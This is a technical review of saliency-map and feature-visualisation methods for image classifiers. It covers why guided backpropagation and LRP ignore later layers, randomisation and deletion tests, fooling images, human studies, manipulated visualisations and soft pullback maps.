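Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation fails. They start with a randomly weighted network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores. They prove that with enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever class is chosen. The gradient and the deconvnet return random noise.

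To see the mechanism in a small example, suppose an image patch is $(1, 0)$ and there are two filters for each of the directions $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. In each pair, one filter has an output weight of $+1$ and the other $-1$. The patch opens the gates of the four filters with directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, because these directions have a positive dot product with it.

- The gradient adds these four with their output weights, and everything cancels.
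- Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, which leaves $(1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0)$, the direction of the patch. For a class with the opposite output weights, it keeps the other filter of each pair and returns $(2, 0)$ again.
- The deconvnet drops the negative weights too but ignores the gates, so it adds one filter from each of the four pairs and gets zero.

With real random weights the cancellation is imperfect, which is why noise remains. If $w$ is a random filter whose entries are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $c$, and $y$ is a patch, then

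$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \mathbf{1}[w \cdot y > 0]\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The filters with open gates therefore point towards the patch on average. The gradient multiplies these filters by output weights that average zero, so their shared component along the patch cancels out. The backward ReLU keeps only the positive output weights, so the shared component remains. The formula divides each patch by its own length, so the result resembles the photograph with its local contrast evened out.

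A realistic number of filters is enough because each filter connects to only a small patch of the image. The number needed for a given accuracy grows with filter size, and a filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours has only 27 weights. In a fully connected network, every unit has a weight for every pixel, so the same averaging takes far more units. On images of 64 by 64 pixels, 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

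Max pooling makes the deconvnet behave like guided backpropagation. A unit with a closed gate outputs zero and is rarely the largest among its neighbours, so the switches seldom send a signal back through it. When Nie and colleagues added max pooling to their random network, the deconvnet produced a recognisable picture instead of noise. This fits the trouble Springenberg and colleagues had with the deconvnet in a network without pooling.

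The argument is looser for trained networks. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out of the map. To explain why the class makes so little difference, Nie and colleagues point out that two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have weights with nearly the same distribution. They infer that all units in that layer send back nearly the same picture. But two units can have the same distribution of weights and arrange them quite differently, so the inference needs support from experiments.

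Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much less with guided backpropagation or the deconvnet than with the gradient. Randomising VGG-16's fully connected layers while keeping its trained convolutional layers barely changed the guided backpropagation map. But randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, and randomising only one in the middle brought back much of the background. Guided backpropagation therefore reflects learned weights. Its map shows which parts of the photograph get through the trained convolutional layers, but very little about what the later layers do with them.

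Adebayo and colleagues had reported that the guided backpropagation map didn't change however much of the network they randomised. Part of that result came from a bug in the original code, which kept the maps identical when early layers were randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf confirm the bug in a footnote to *When Explanations Lie* (2019), but the finding about later layers stands.

In another experiment, Nie and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to make VGG-16 classify a panda as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the maps from guided backpropagation and the deconvnet hardly changed. Nie and colleagues take this as further evidence that the gradient is sensitive to the class. The result is good evidence against the other two methods, because their maps hardly changed when the classification did. It is weaker evidence for the gradient,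 because Smilkov and colleagues saw the gradient change even where the label stayed the same.

### Backward rules that forget the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in a wider family of methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a class score, divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. A popular variant, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions, so each backward step multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries.

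Suppose a network has two units per layer, and every backward step uses the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the signal for "cat" start as $(1, 0)$ and the signal for "dog" as $(0, 1)$. After one layer they are $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$. After three they are about $(0.58, 0.42)$ and $(0.56, 0.44)$. Each layer takes a weighted average, which shrinks the difference to 30% of its previous size, and both signals approach $(0.57, 0.43)$. A matrix with negative entries can prevent this. The matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ turns the two starting signals into $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and they stay perpendicular through any number of layers.

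Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every vector to the same line. The layers nearest the class scores then affect only the scale of the map, and normalising the map for display removes that effect. Convolutions slow this convergence because each unit mixes only nearby inputs.

To measure the size of this effect in real networks, the team replaced the backward signal at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, propagated both back and compared their directions. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 under nearly all the modified rules. With the $z^+$ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the rule's explanations of "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

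DeepLIFT was the exception among the modified rules and did not converge. It compares the network's activity on the image with its activity on a reference image, and it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other as they are passed back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This strongly supports their explanation, because they had changed only one part of the method. LRP also stopped converging when negative contributions had enough weight, but its maps became noisy.

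PatternNet, the method of Kindermans and colleagues that replaces weights with patterns, converged quickly. Multiplying a weight vector by the covariance of a layer's inputs pulls it towards the direction in which those inputs vary most. Almost all the pattern matrices for VGG-16 were dominated by a single direction, with the largest singular value more than six times the next. Sixt and colleagues allow that such convergence might even be desirable for recovering a signal in the data, but it is a poor way to explain why the network chose one class over another.

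Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet also failed in this study, but for a different reason. The theorem does not apply to them because their backward ReLU stops the signal from passing through a fixed chain of matrices. Sixt and colleagues defer to the image-recovery theory for an explanation.

### What the randomisation test can establish

If a photograph contains only one object, a trained network and an untrained one may both produce maps that highlight that object, and the trained network's map may be correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argues that this confounds the original experiments, which used MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs. It describes tasks in which the correct map is known. In one, each image paired an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the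 label. After fine-tuning on these pairs, a ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy. The gradient and guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso, whereas for an untrained network they highlighted both objects.

So guided backpropagation passes a randomisation test if the task requires the network to ignore part of the picture. Nie and colleagues' results suggest this may be because fine-tuning taught the convolutional layers to filter out the baboon, and guided backpropagation shows what those layers let through. Such a map can show what a network has learned to ignore and still be nearly the same for every class. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* concludes that the test may be too weak to rank methods.

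Another objection is that randomising from the top down largely preserves the scale of the activations, so units with large activations keep contributing strongly to the map. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) attribute this argument to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) and dispute it in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They sent signals back through only the most active tenth of a VGG-16 layer's units, and then through only the least active tenth of those that were active at all. The two sets of maps differed when the signals started in a low layer but became the same when they started in a high one. Large activations therefore can't be the main reason the maps ignore the top layers.

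Zheng and colleagues give one explanation for guided backpropagation, the $z^+$ rule and related methods. All of them remove negative terms during the backward pass, which aligns the signal more closely with the activations of each layer it passes through, and finally with the image. This also happens with random weights as long as they point in all directions equally, so they need not follow the normal distribution that Nie and colleagues had assumed. In VGG-16, the cosine similarity between map and image rose as the researchers applied the modified rules to more layers, and was higher with random weights than with trained ones.

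Zheng and colleagues also deleted weights instead of randomising them. In the fully connected layers they kept only 0.25% of the input units, and in the convolutional layers only the first row and column of each filter. The maps then lost much of their content. They present this as evidence against the convergence theory, which they take to predict that no change to the top layers affects the maps. But the theory predicts this only when convergence is complete, and Sixt and colleagues themselves say that convolutions converge slowly. The deletion test also doesn't show that the maps contain information about the class.

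They read these maps as showing which information in the image the network takes in, not how much each pixel counted towards the answer. To check whether that information is enough for the network, they fed guided backpropagation's maps back into a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the evidence for the class in its last layer with the evidence from the original images. The scores formed two clusters. For some images the map produced much the same evidence as the original, and for others very different evidence. The network's answers were more often correct for images in the first cluster. This tests the drawn pattern itself, which the grey square of Zeiler and Fergus could not do. But a map that mostly copies the image should produce a similar response for that reason alone, so a high score does not show whether the map depicts a learned feature or just copies the image well.

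Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a vision transformer's layers one by one, finds that its maps change, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a picture of the weights themselves would also change when they were randomised. For gradient maps, low similarity after randomisation may also partly reflect the instability of gradients. A useful baseline would be the similarity between the gradient maps of two properly trained networks, or of one network for two almost identical images.

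### Deleting the highlighted pixels

Removal tests check a map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest, usually by setting them to zero, and measuring how far the network's performance falls. A steep fall is evidence that the map is good. Some versions delete the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case performance should fall only slightly if the map is good.

These tests can give very different results from randomisation. The attribution method of Kindermans and colleagues did best in their patch test, but Sixt and colleagues found that its maps barely depend on the later layers. Both results can be right, because deleting an object's outlines and textures damages almost any classifier's answer. A map that highlights them can therefore do well without containing anything specific to the class. Even an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, might do well.

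Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to altered pixels applies here too, because the network has never seen images full of blacked-out pixels. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", addresses this by training a new network on the altered images. Sixt and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly on ROAR, both worse than a random ranking of the pixels. ROAR therefore doesn't distinguish methods that depend on the later layers from methods that don't.

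Retraining introduces its own problems. Suppose two pixels contain the same signal and the original network uses only one of them. A correct map ranks that pixel first, but after it is deleted the new network can use the other, so accuracy doesn't fall. Deletion can also add a clue. If a map traces a dog, deleting its top pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. Random deletion leaves no such clue, which might explain how methods with recognisable maps could do worse than random deletion.

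### Changing the map but not the answer

A map can also change when the answer stays the same. The two-pixel network from the first section has a logit of 1.53 for the image $(0.5, 0.49)$ and a gradient of $(6, -3)$. Brightening the second pixel by 0.02 opens the gate of unit $b$. The logit falls only to 1.52, but the gradient becomes $(1, 2)$, so the most important pixel in the map is now the second instead of the first.

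Attackers can produce such changes on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues cite two groups who manipulated saliency maps, and *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that an attacker with full access to a network can choose an image's label and its map largely independently. Changing the network instead of the image can also alter the maps, as with Srinivas and Fleuret's shared logit function. Sixt and colleagues cite work that used slight changes to the architecture to alter Grad-CAM's maps arbitrarily.

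The gradient is still correct despite these results. In the two-pixel network, each gradient gives the exact slope at its own image. But the slope does not show why the network gave its answer, because the slope changes from one side of the gate to the other even though the answer stays the same.

### Results on the four tests

| Method | Sensitivity: adding the map raises the logit | Randomisation: the map depends on learned weights | Naming: people recognise the map |
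|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes, for a small enough step | Passes | Seldom |
| SmoothGrad | Yes, for the mean logit over noisy copies | Passes with shuffled labels | More often |
| Gradient times image | Yes, if no pixel value is negative | Signs pass, outlines fail | Often, helped by the image |
| Integrated Gradients | Not guaranteed | Signs pass, outlines fail | Often, helped by the image |
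| Deconvnet | Not guaranteed | Fails for later layers | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Not guaranteed | Fails for later layers, passes for early ones | Yes |
| LRP with the $z^+$ rule | Not guaranteed | Fails for later layers | Yes, mostly outlines |

The entry for the gradient times the image follows from the approximation in the first section. Adding $x_i g_i$ to each pixel raises the logit by an amount proportional to $\sum_i x_i g_i^2$, which cannot be negative if the pixel values aren't. The image-recovery theory suggests how guided backpropagation can fail the sensitivity test. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying every pixel value by 1.1 also multiplies every logit by 1.1, so negative logits become more negative. If a map were an exact copy of the image, adding it would therefore lower any negative logit, including that of the class the map was supposed to explain.

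None of these experiments tests generalisation, meaning whether a pattern predicts the labels of new images. The methods that largely copy the photograph would probably pass such a test, since a second network could learn to classify the copies much as it learns to classify photographs, but the information would come from the photographs. A gradient that looks like noise contains no recognisable copy, so if a second network could learn real classes from perturbations of that kind, the information would have to come from what the first network had learned.

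## Images made by following the gradient

Saliency maps start from a photograph, so much of what people recognise in them may come from the photograph. Activation maximisation can start from random noise instead. It computes the gradient of a chosen unit's response $f(x)$, moves the image a small step along it, computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats this many times:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x f(x)$$

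Here $\eta$ sets the step size. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that the search can reach a local maximum at best, so starting from a different point may produce a different image.

The procedure closely resembles an adversarial attack. Szegedy and colleagues' search becomes activation maximisation for a class if the image no longer has to stay close to a photograph. Researchers also apply activation maximisation to single neurons and to whole feature maps (channels). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made most of the images in *Feature Visualization* for channels of GoogLeNet.

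### From noise to legible pictures

When Olah and colleagues followed the gradient without constraints, they got images full of fine, meaningless speckle to which the network responded strongly. A long search also produced some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the speckle still dominated. They don't fully understand why the speckle forms, but they suspect strides and pooling, which put grid patterns into the gradient. Each step of the search can add more of the same pattern.

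One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image at each step. This suppresses speckle but also weakens genuine edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that a pattern has to excite the unit in many positions. Suppose a filter with weights $(1, -1)$ moves two pixels at a time over a row with the values 1, −1, 1, −1, measured from mid-grey. Its responses sum to 4. If the pattern shifts by one pixel, they sum to −4, so the average over the two positions is zero.

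A third remedy is to search in different coordinates. Olah and colleagues described the image as a sum of waves instead of pixels, and scaled the waves so that every frequency has equal energy in natural images. They removed correlations between colours in a similar way. The search can still form fine patterns, but more slowly. Their published images used 2,560 steps and combined this method with random shifts of up to 16 pixels and then up to 8 more, rotations of up to 5 degrees, and rescaling by up to 5%.

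The change of coordinates has the same effect as the covariance correction in the haze example. Let $C$ be the covariance of pixels in natural images and write $x = C^{1/2} z$, so that the entries of $z$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $C^{1/2} \nabla_x f$. A plain gradient step in $z$ then changes the pixels by

$$\Delta x = C^{1/2} \Delta z = \eta \, C \, \nabla_x f$$

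For the haze detector, a search over pixels would produce an image of the filter, $(1, -1)$, while a search over $z$ would produce the signal's pattern, $(1, 0)$. The second image is better, but because of data statistics that the researcher supplied. Wave coordinates contain only averages over all positions and photographs, so they can make an image smoother but can hardly add an object to it.

A learned prior can add much more to the image. In one version, a generator network turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and the search adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels. Like the covariance correction, the generator may draw grass for a cow detector that ignores grass. Olah and colleagues found that learned priors give the most photorealistic results, but warned that it may be unclear which parts of an image came from the vision network and which from the prior.

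They also showed that the direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures distance. The steepest direction contains more fine speckle than the plain gradient if distance is the largest change to any pixel, as in the fast gradient sign method, and less if distance is measured in the wave coordinates. An attack and a visualisation can therefore use the same gradient and differ only in how they measure the size of a change.

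These constraints are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) uses random transformations, with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels, to draw features found by a sparse autoencoder. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed constraints may bring in outside bias. It also criticises methods that steer an image generator with text prompts, because a prompt loses information about the image it describes. It proposes EnergyDPS to avoid that loss.

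### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, looked for images that AlexNet would classify with high confidence, whether or not people could recognise them. Their main searches used evolution instead of gradients. A program altered images at random and kept those with a higher probability for some class. In the direct encoding, every pixel value could change independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

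With the direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although static-like images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. With the indirect encoding, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 generations. People would not recognise these images unprompted, but once they know the class, they can often see a reason for it. The baseball image has red stitching on white, the starfish image has orange and blue, and the remote control image has a grid of buttons. In many images, removing some of the repeated elements lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues inferred that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects.

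Goodfellow and colleagues replied that the rich geometric structure came from the search procedure. They fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to a maxout network trained on MNIST, and it gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of them. On CIFAR-10, they took one gradient step from a noise image towards a chosen class. The step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. The images still looked like noise, so a picture doesn't need geometric structure to fool these networks. They acknowledged that ImageNet might require a more elaborate search.

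Their reply explains the repetition and symmetry, which the indirect encoding favours for any class, but not why the baseball got stitching and the remote control got buttons, since both used the same encoding. On MNIST, evolved images that the network classified as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Similar features appeared in 50 further runs. Differences between classes that recur in independent runs with the same encoding have to come from the network.

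In activation maximisation, too, texture that appears in the images for every unit may be due to the constraint, while content that appears for only one unit depends on that unit. Comparing units is less helpful with a learned prior, because a generator might draw a whole cow around an ear even if the unit responds only to the ear.

Another check is to show the images to a different visual system. Nguyen and colleagues found that some images fooled both the network used to evolve them and a second network, while others fooled only the first. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) extends the check to human brains. It builds models that predict brain-scan responses from a vision network's activity, synthesises images to maximise the predicted responses, and reports that such images can modulate responses in human visual cortex.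 This is evidence that at least some of the images' content isn't specific to one network, though it doesn't separate that content from what the constraints add.

### Whether the images help people predict a unit

Olah and colleagues argued that synthetic images have an advantage over photographs because optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. One of their own examples shows why people still need both. An image for one unit suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated several images for the unit and added a term to make them differ, some had no eyes, and the images had mostly fur texture in common. The photographs that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

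*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn from such images. Participants saw either synthetic images or photographs that activated a GoogLeNet channel very strongly or very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. The two experiments had 10 and 23 participants, respectively.

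Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim about causes more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, covering a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's response most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. They recruited 323 people online, and the two lead researchers also did the task.

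| Task | Reference images | Correct with synthetic | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the activating photograph, first experiment | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Same task, second experiment | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Same task, second experiment | 1 strong | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Choose the less damaging covered square | 9 strong | 67 ± 4% | 66–67% |

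Guessing would give 50% in every row. In the first task, participants without reference images scored close to that level, so the synthetic images did help. Photographs helped more. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

In the covered-square task, people without reference images were right 60 ± 3% of the time, and simply choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%. Synthetic images raised people's accuracy by about seven percentage points over having no reference images, no more than photographs did. This is evidence against the claimed advantage of synthetic images, but the test is coarse. The square covers 16% of GoogLeNet's usual 224 by 224 pixel input, so it often can't separate a dog's eye from the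 rest of its face. Synthetic images should help most with distinctions of this kind.

In the first task, natural references may also have had an advantage because the photographs to be judged were natural too. Borowski and colleagues answer that an explanation is meant to predict how units respond to natural images. That is a good answer if the question is whether the method is useful, but it matters less for whether the synthetic picture is accurate, since people may struggle to match even an accurate pattern to a photograph.

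In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the first task to nine networks and 767 units and collected over 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network on which the researchers compared the two. Adversarially training a ResNet-50 made its synthetic images considerably more helpful, but photographs were still far better.

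These tests all used the photographs that produced the most extreme responses. For two networks, the 2023 team also ran the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and dropped sharply with natural ones. So people who see only the images that most excite a unit, whether synthetic or natural, learn little about how it responds to less extreme photographs.

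A whole photograph can also fail to show what activates a unit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that early-layer features of a sparse autoencoder often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the paper displays the most activating patches instead.

### Changing the picture but not the behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how they classify photographs. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The researchers add a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and combine the three into a new unit:

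$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max\big(0,\, F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

If $k$ is large, the first term is zero for photographs, so $A = F$ and the unit responds to feathers. For synthetic images the second term is zero, so $A = D$ and activation maximisation produces an image of a doughnut. The classifier distinguished synthetic images from photographs with 99.49% accuracy. This is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything close to a photograph.

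The researchers put a copy of this circuit on every class unit of GoogLeNet, which let them swap the units' visualisations or replace them with the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. A second method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that visualisations usually drive a unit far beyond any response it gives to photographs. The researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that are inactive within the natural range and control the response above it. All 512 units of one layer then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy did not change.

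These networks show that a visualisation can be unrelated to a unit's behaviour on photographs, so an auditor who receives a network from someone else can't rely on visualisations alone. Such circuits have to be built in deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. They measured whether visualisations of its classes activated the same units in each layer as photographs of those classes did. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

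The similarity score was roughly 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza is. The score rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that the visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images.

A score of 1 may be an unrealistic standard, because photographs of a class often share a background, which a picture that isolates the cause of a response should leave out. But the missing background can hardly explain a score near 0 in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. If the visualisation contained a cat's ears and paws in a form that the network treats as ears and paws, it should resemble photographs of cats at least somewhat more than photographs of pizza. The result covers only class units in one network, visualised with one method.

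The researchers also proved that knowing where a function is highest and lowest, and its values there, generally isn't enough to predict its values elsewhere. This holds even for weighted sums. Suppose two units each take two pixels between 0 and 1, and one computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ while the other computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Where each sum is highest and lowest depends only on the signs of its weights, which are all positive here. Both units are therefore highest for a white image, $(1, 1)$, and lowest for a black one, $(0, 0)$, so their visualisations are identical. But for the image $(1, 0)$, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

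The theorem rules out a guarantee, but visualisations of a trained network can still be informative, and people in the first prediction task did learn something from them. The experiments show that a visualisation cannot be read by itself as an account of how the network handles photographs. The weaker claim that the unit responds strongly to the image still holds, because the search measures that response at every step. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. They want researchers to combine it with other evidence, such as dataset examples, although they note that those can be manipulated too.

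### Starting from a photograph

A search that starts from a photograph and stays near it might avoid the unnatural paths. Earlier attempts needed an adversarially trained network or a separate image generator to produce visible, sensible changes. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that needs neither. PullbackAscent, by Satkiewicz and colleagues, also starts from a photograph but changes the backward pass. Feature accentuation keeps the exact gradient and maximises

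$$f(\tau(x)) - \lambda \, \lVert h(\tau(x)) - h(\tau(x_0)) \rVert$$

where $x_0$ is the photograph, $\tau$ a random crop with added noise, and $h$ the activity of a chosen layer. Each step averages over 16 such crops, and the search again uses wave coordinates. The second term keeps the network's response to the new image close to its response to the photograph.

The choice of $h$ largely determines what people see. If $h$ is the pixels themselves, faint patterns appear across the whole image, much like an adversarial perturbation. If $h$ is an early layer, the changes become visible and concentrate on the parts of the photograph that drive the unit. If $h$ is a very deep layer, distortions appear. The paper suggests that early edge detectors amplify faint differences between pixels, so limiting their activity suppresses speckle. The network's early layers therefore supply part of the constraint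 that makes the picture legible.

In a test modelled on that of Geirhos and colleagues, accentuated images followed paths similar to those of natural images of the class. On average they were closer to the natural images than the natural images were to each other. This result follows partly from the method, because the search starts from a photograph and the second term penalises departures from the activity that photograph produces. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the images become more like ordinary feature visualisations. The test therefore shows that the constraint works, but not that the added details are the ones the unit responds to in the original photograph.

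When the search starts from a photograph of an iguana and raises the logit for "school bus", it adds school-bus features to the iguana, even though "school bus" is one of the classes that the photograph most inhibits. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. To avoid this, the paper shows the changes only where a saliency map marks the photograph as important for the unit. The map is scaled against many other photographs, so that an image without the feature can come out blank. The result also depends on whether the saliency map is faithful.

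## Changing or learning the backward pass

Feature accentuation produces legible images from the exact gradient by constraining the search. Satkiewicz and colleagues think the problem is the gradient itself. They argue that ordinary pretrained networks already contain directions that people can read, and that changing the backward pass is enough to reveal them, without a learned prior, image penalties or retraining. If they are right, the speckle in a saliency map comes from the gradient's dependence on individual gates and reveals little about what the network learned.

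### The linear map behind a single image

For any one image, every gate in a ReLU network is either open or closed. Each layer therefore multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then by a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. Leaving the units' constant terms aside for now, the product of all these matrices is a single matrix $W(x)$, and the network's output is

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

Let $u$ be a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The class's score is the dot product of $u$ with $f(x)$, and moving the matrix to the other side of the dot product gives

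$$s_u(x) = u \cdot W(x)\,x = \big(W(x)^\top u\big) \cdot x$$

The vector $W(x)^\top u$ is the pullback. It has one entry per colour value, and its dot product with the image is exactly the score.

In a ReLU network, the pullback equals the gradient because $W(x)$ is constant within each linear region, so the derivative of $W(x)\,x$ is $W(x)$. For ReLU networks with max pooling, the pullback by itself is therefore as speckled as any other gradient map.

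When a network has constant terms, its score is the pullback's dot product with the image plus a remainder. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, write a ReLU network's output as a sum over paths, as Balduzzi and colleagues did for its gradient. Each layer's constants add a sum over the paths that start at that layer. These added sums make up the remainder, which can be the whole score. For example, the levelled-off function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ has a closed gate at $x = 2$, so its pullback is zero although its output is 1.

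Satkiewicz and colleagues reply that constants mainly shift which gates are open and have no direction of their own in pixel space. This is a fair defence of the pullback as a direction, but in making it they give up the claim that the pullback accounts for the score.

### Where pullback and gradient differ

The two differ when a layer's gates are smooth. The SiLU unit multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\sigma(z)$ that rises gradually from 0 to 1. The pullback treats this factor as fixed, while the gradient also counts the change in the factor:

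$$\text{pullback: } \sigma(z) \qquad\qquad \text{gradient: } \sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big)$$

At $z = 1$ these are 0.73 and 0.93. At $z = -2$ they are 0.12 and −0.09, so the pullback has the opposite sign to the unit's actual response.

Layer normalisation, which transformers use, subtracts the mean of a set of activities and divides by their standard deviation. If there are only two activities, the larger always becomes 1 and the smaller −1, so a small change to either has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. The pullback treats the mean and standard deviation as constants, so the signal still passes back through the layer.

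For each image patch, an attention layer computes a set of weights $A$ that sum to one and outputs the weighted average $AV$ of all the patches' value vectors $V$. Both $A$ and $V$ depend on the image. The pullback holds $A$ fixed and sends the signal back only through $V$, whereas the gradient also includes each pixel's effect on $A$.

For layers like these, the equation $f(x) = W(x)\,x$ doesn't determine $W(x)$. Suppose a unit outputs the product $x_1 x_2$ and its inputs are 2 and 3. If we treat the first input as the gate, the pullback is $(0, 2)$. If we treat the second as the gate, it is $(3, 0)$. Both have a dot product of 6 with the input, the correct output, but they give all the credit to different inputs. The gradient is $(3, 2)$, and its dot product with the input is 12. Treating attention weights as gates and values as the signal is a natural choice, but it gives little weight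 in the map to a pixel that matters mainly because it redirects attention.

### Softer gates on the way back

In convolutional networks with ReLUs, any improvement has to come from a second step. Satkiewicz and colleagues suppose that most images express a feature only in part. A dog's ear might leave its unit just below the threshold, so the gate stays closed and the ear is missing from the pullback. They would rather show the average pullback over similar images, including some where the gate is open.

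If a unit's input is $z$ for the present image, and is normally distributed around $z$ with standard deviation $\tau$ for similar images, the gate is open in a fraction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[z + \tau\epsilon > 0]\big] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\tau}\right)$$

of them, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The backward pass multiplies the signal by this fraction instead of by 1 or 0. With the team's setting of $\tau = 0.6$, a unit at −0.3 passes 31% of its signal, and a unit at −3 passes practically nothing.

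The backward pass treats max pooling similarly. It divides the signal among the competing responses in proportion to $e^{z_i/\tau}$, with $\tau = 0.3$, instead of sending all of it to the largest. Two responses of 1.0 and 0.9 receive 58% and 42% of the signal. The forward pass keeps its hard gates and switches, so the network's outputs stay the same.

In the two-pixel network, brightening the second pixel from 0.49 to 0.51 changed the exact gradient from $(6, -3)$ to $(1, 2)$, but it changes the soft pullback only from $(2.35, 0.06)$ to $(2.22, 0.15)$. However, the soft pullback's dot product with the image no longer equals the logit. For the image $(0.5, 0.2)$, the soft pullback is $(3.91, -1.18)$ and the dot product is 1.72, while the logit is 2.4. The map now includes unit $b$, which contributed nothing to this logit. Similarly, a picture of the dog might show an ear that the network did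 not respond to in this photograph.

The derivation also assumes that gates vary independently. Suppose two gates on a path always open and close together, and are open half the time. The path is then open half the time, but multiplying the two gates' averages gives a quarter. Gates that respond to the same pixels are rarely independent, so the soft pullback is a rough estimate of the average pullback. SmoothGrad's average doesn't need this assumption, but it takes far longer to compute. For ten images on a ResNet50, Satkiewicz and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds for the gradient, 0.10 for the soft pullback and 2.6 for SmoothGrad.

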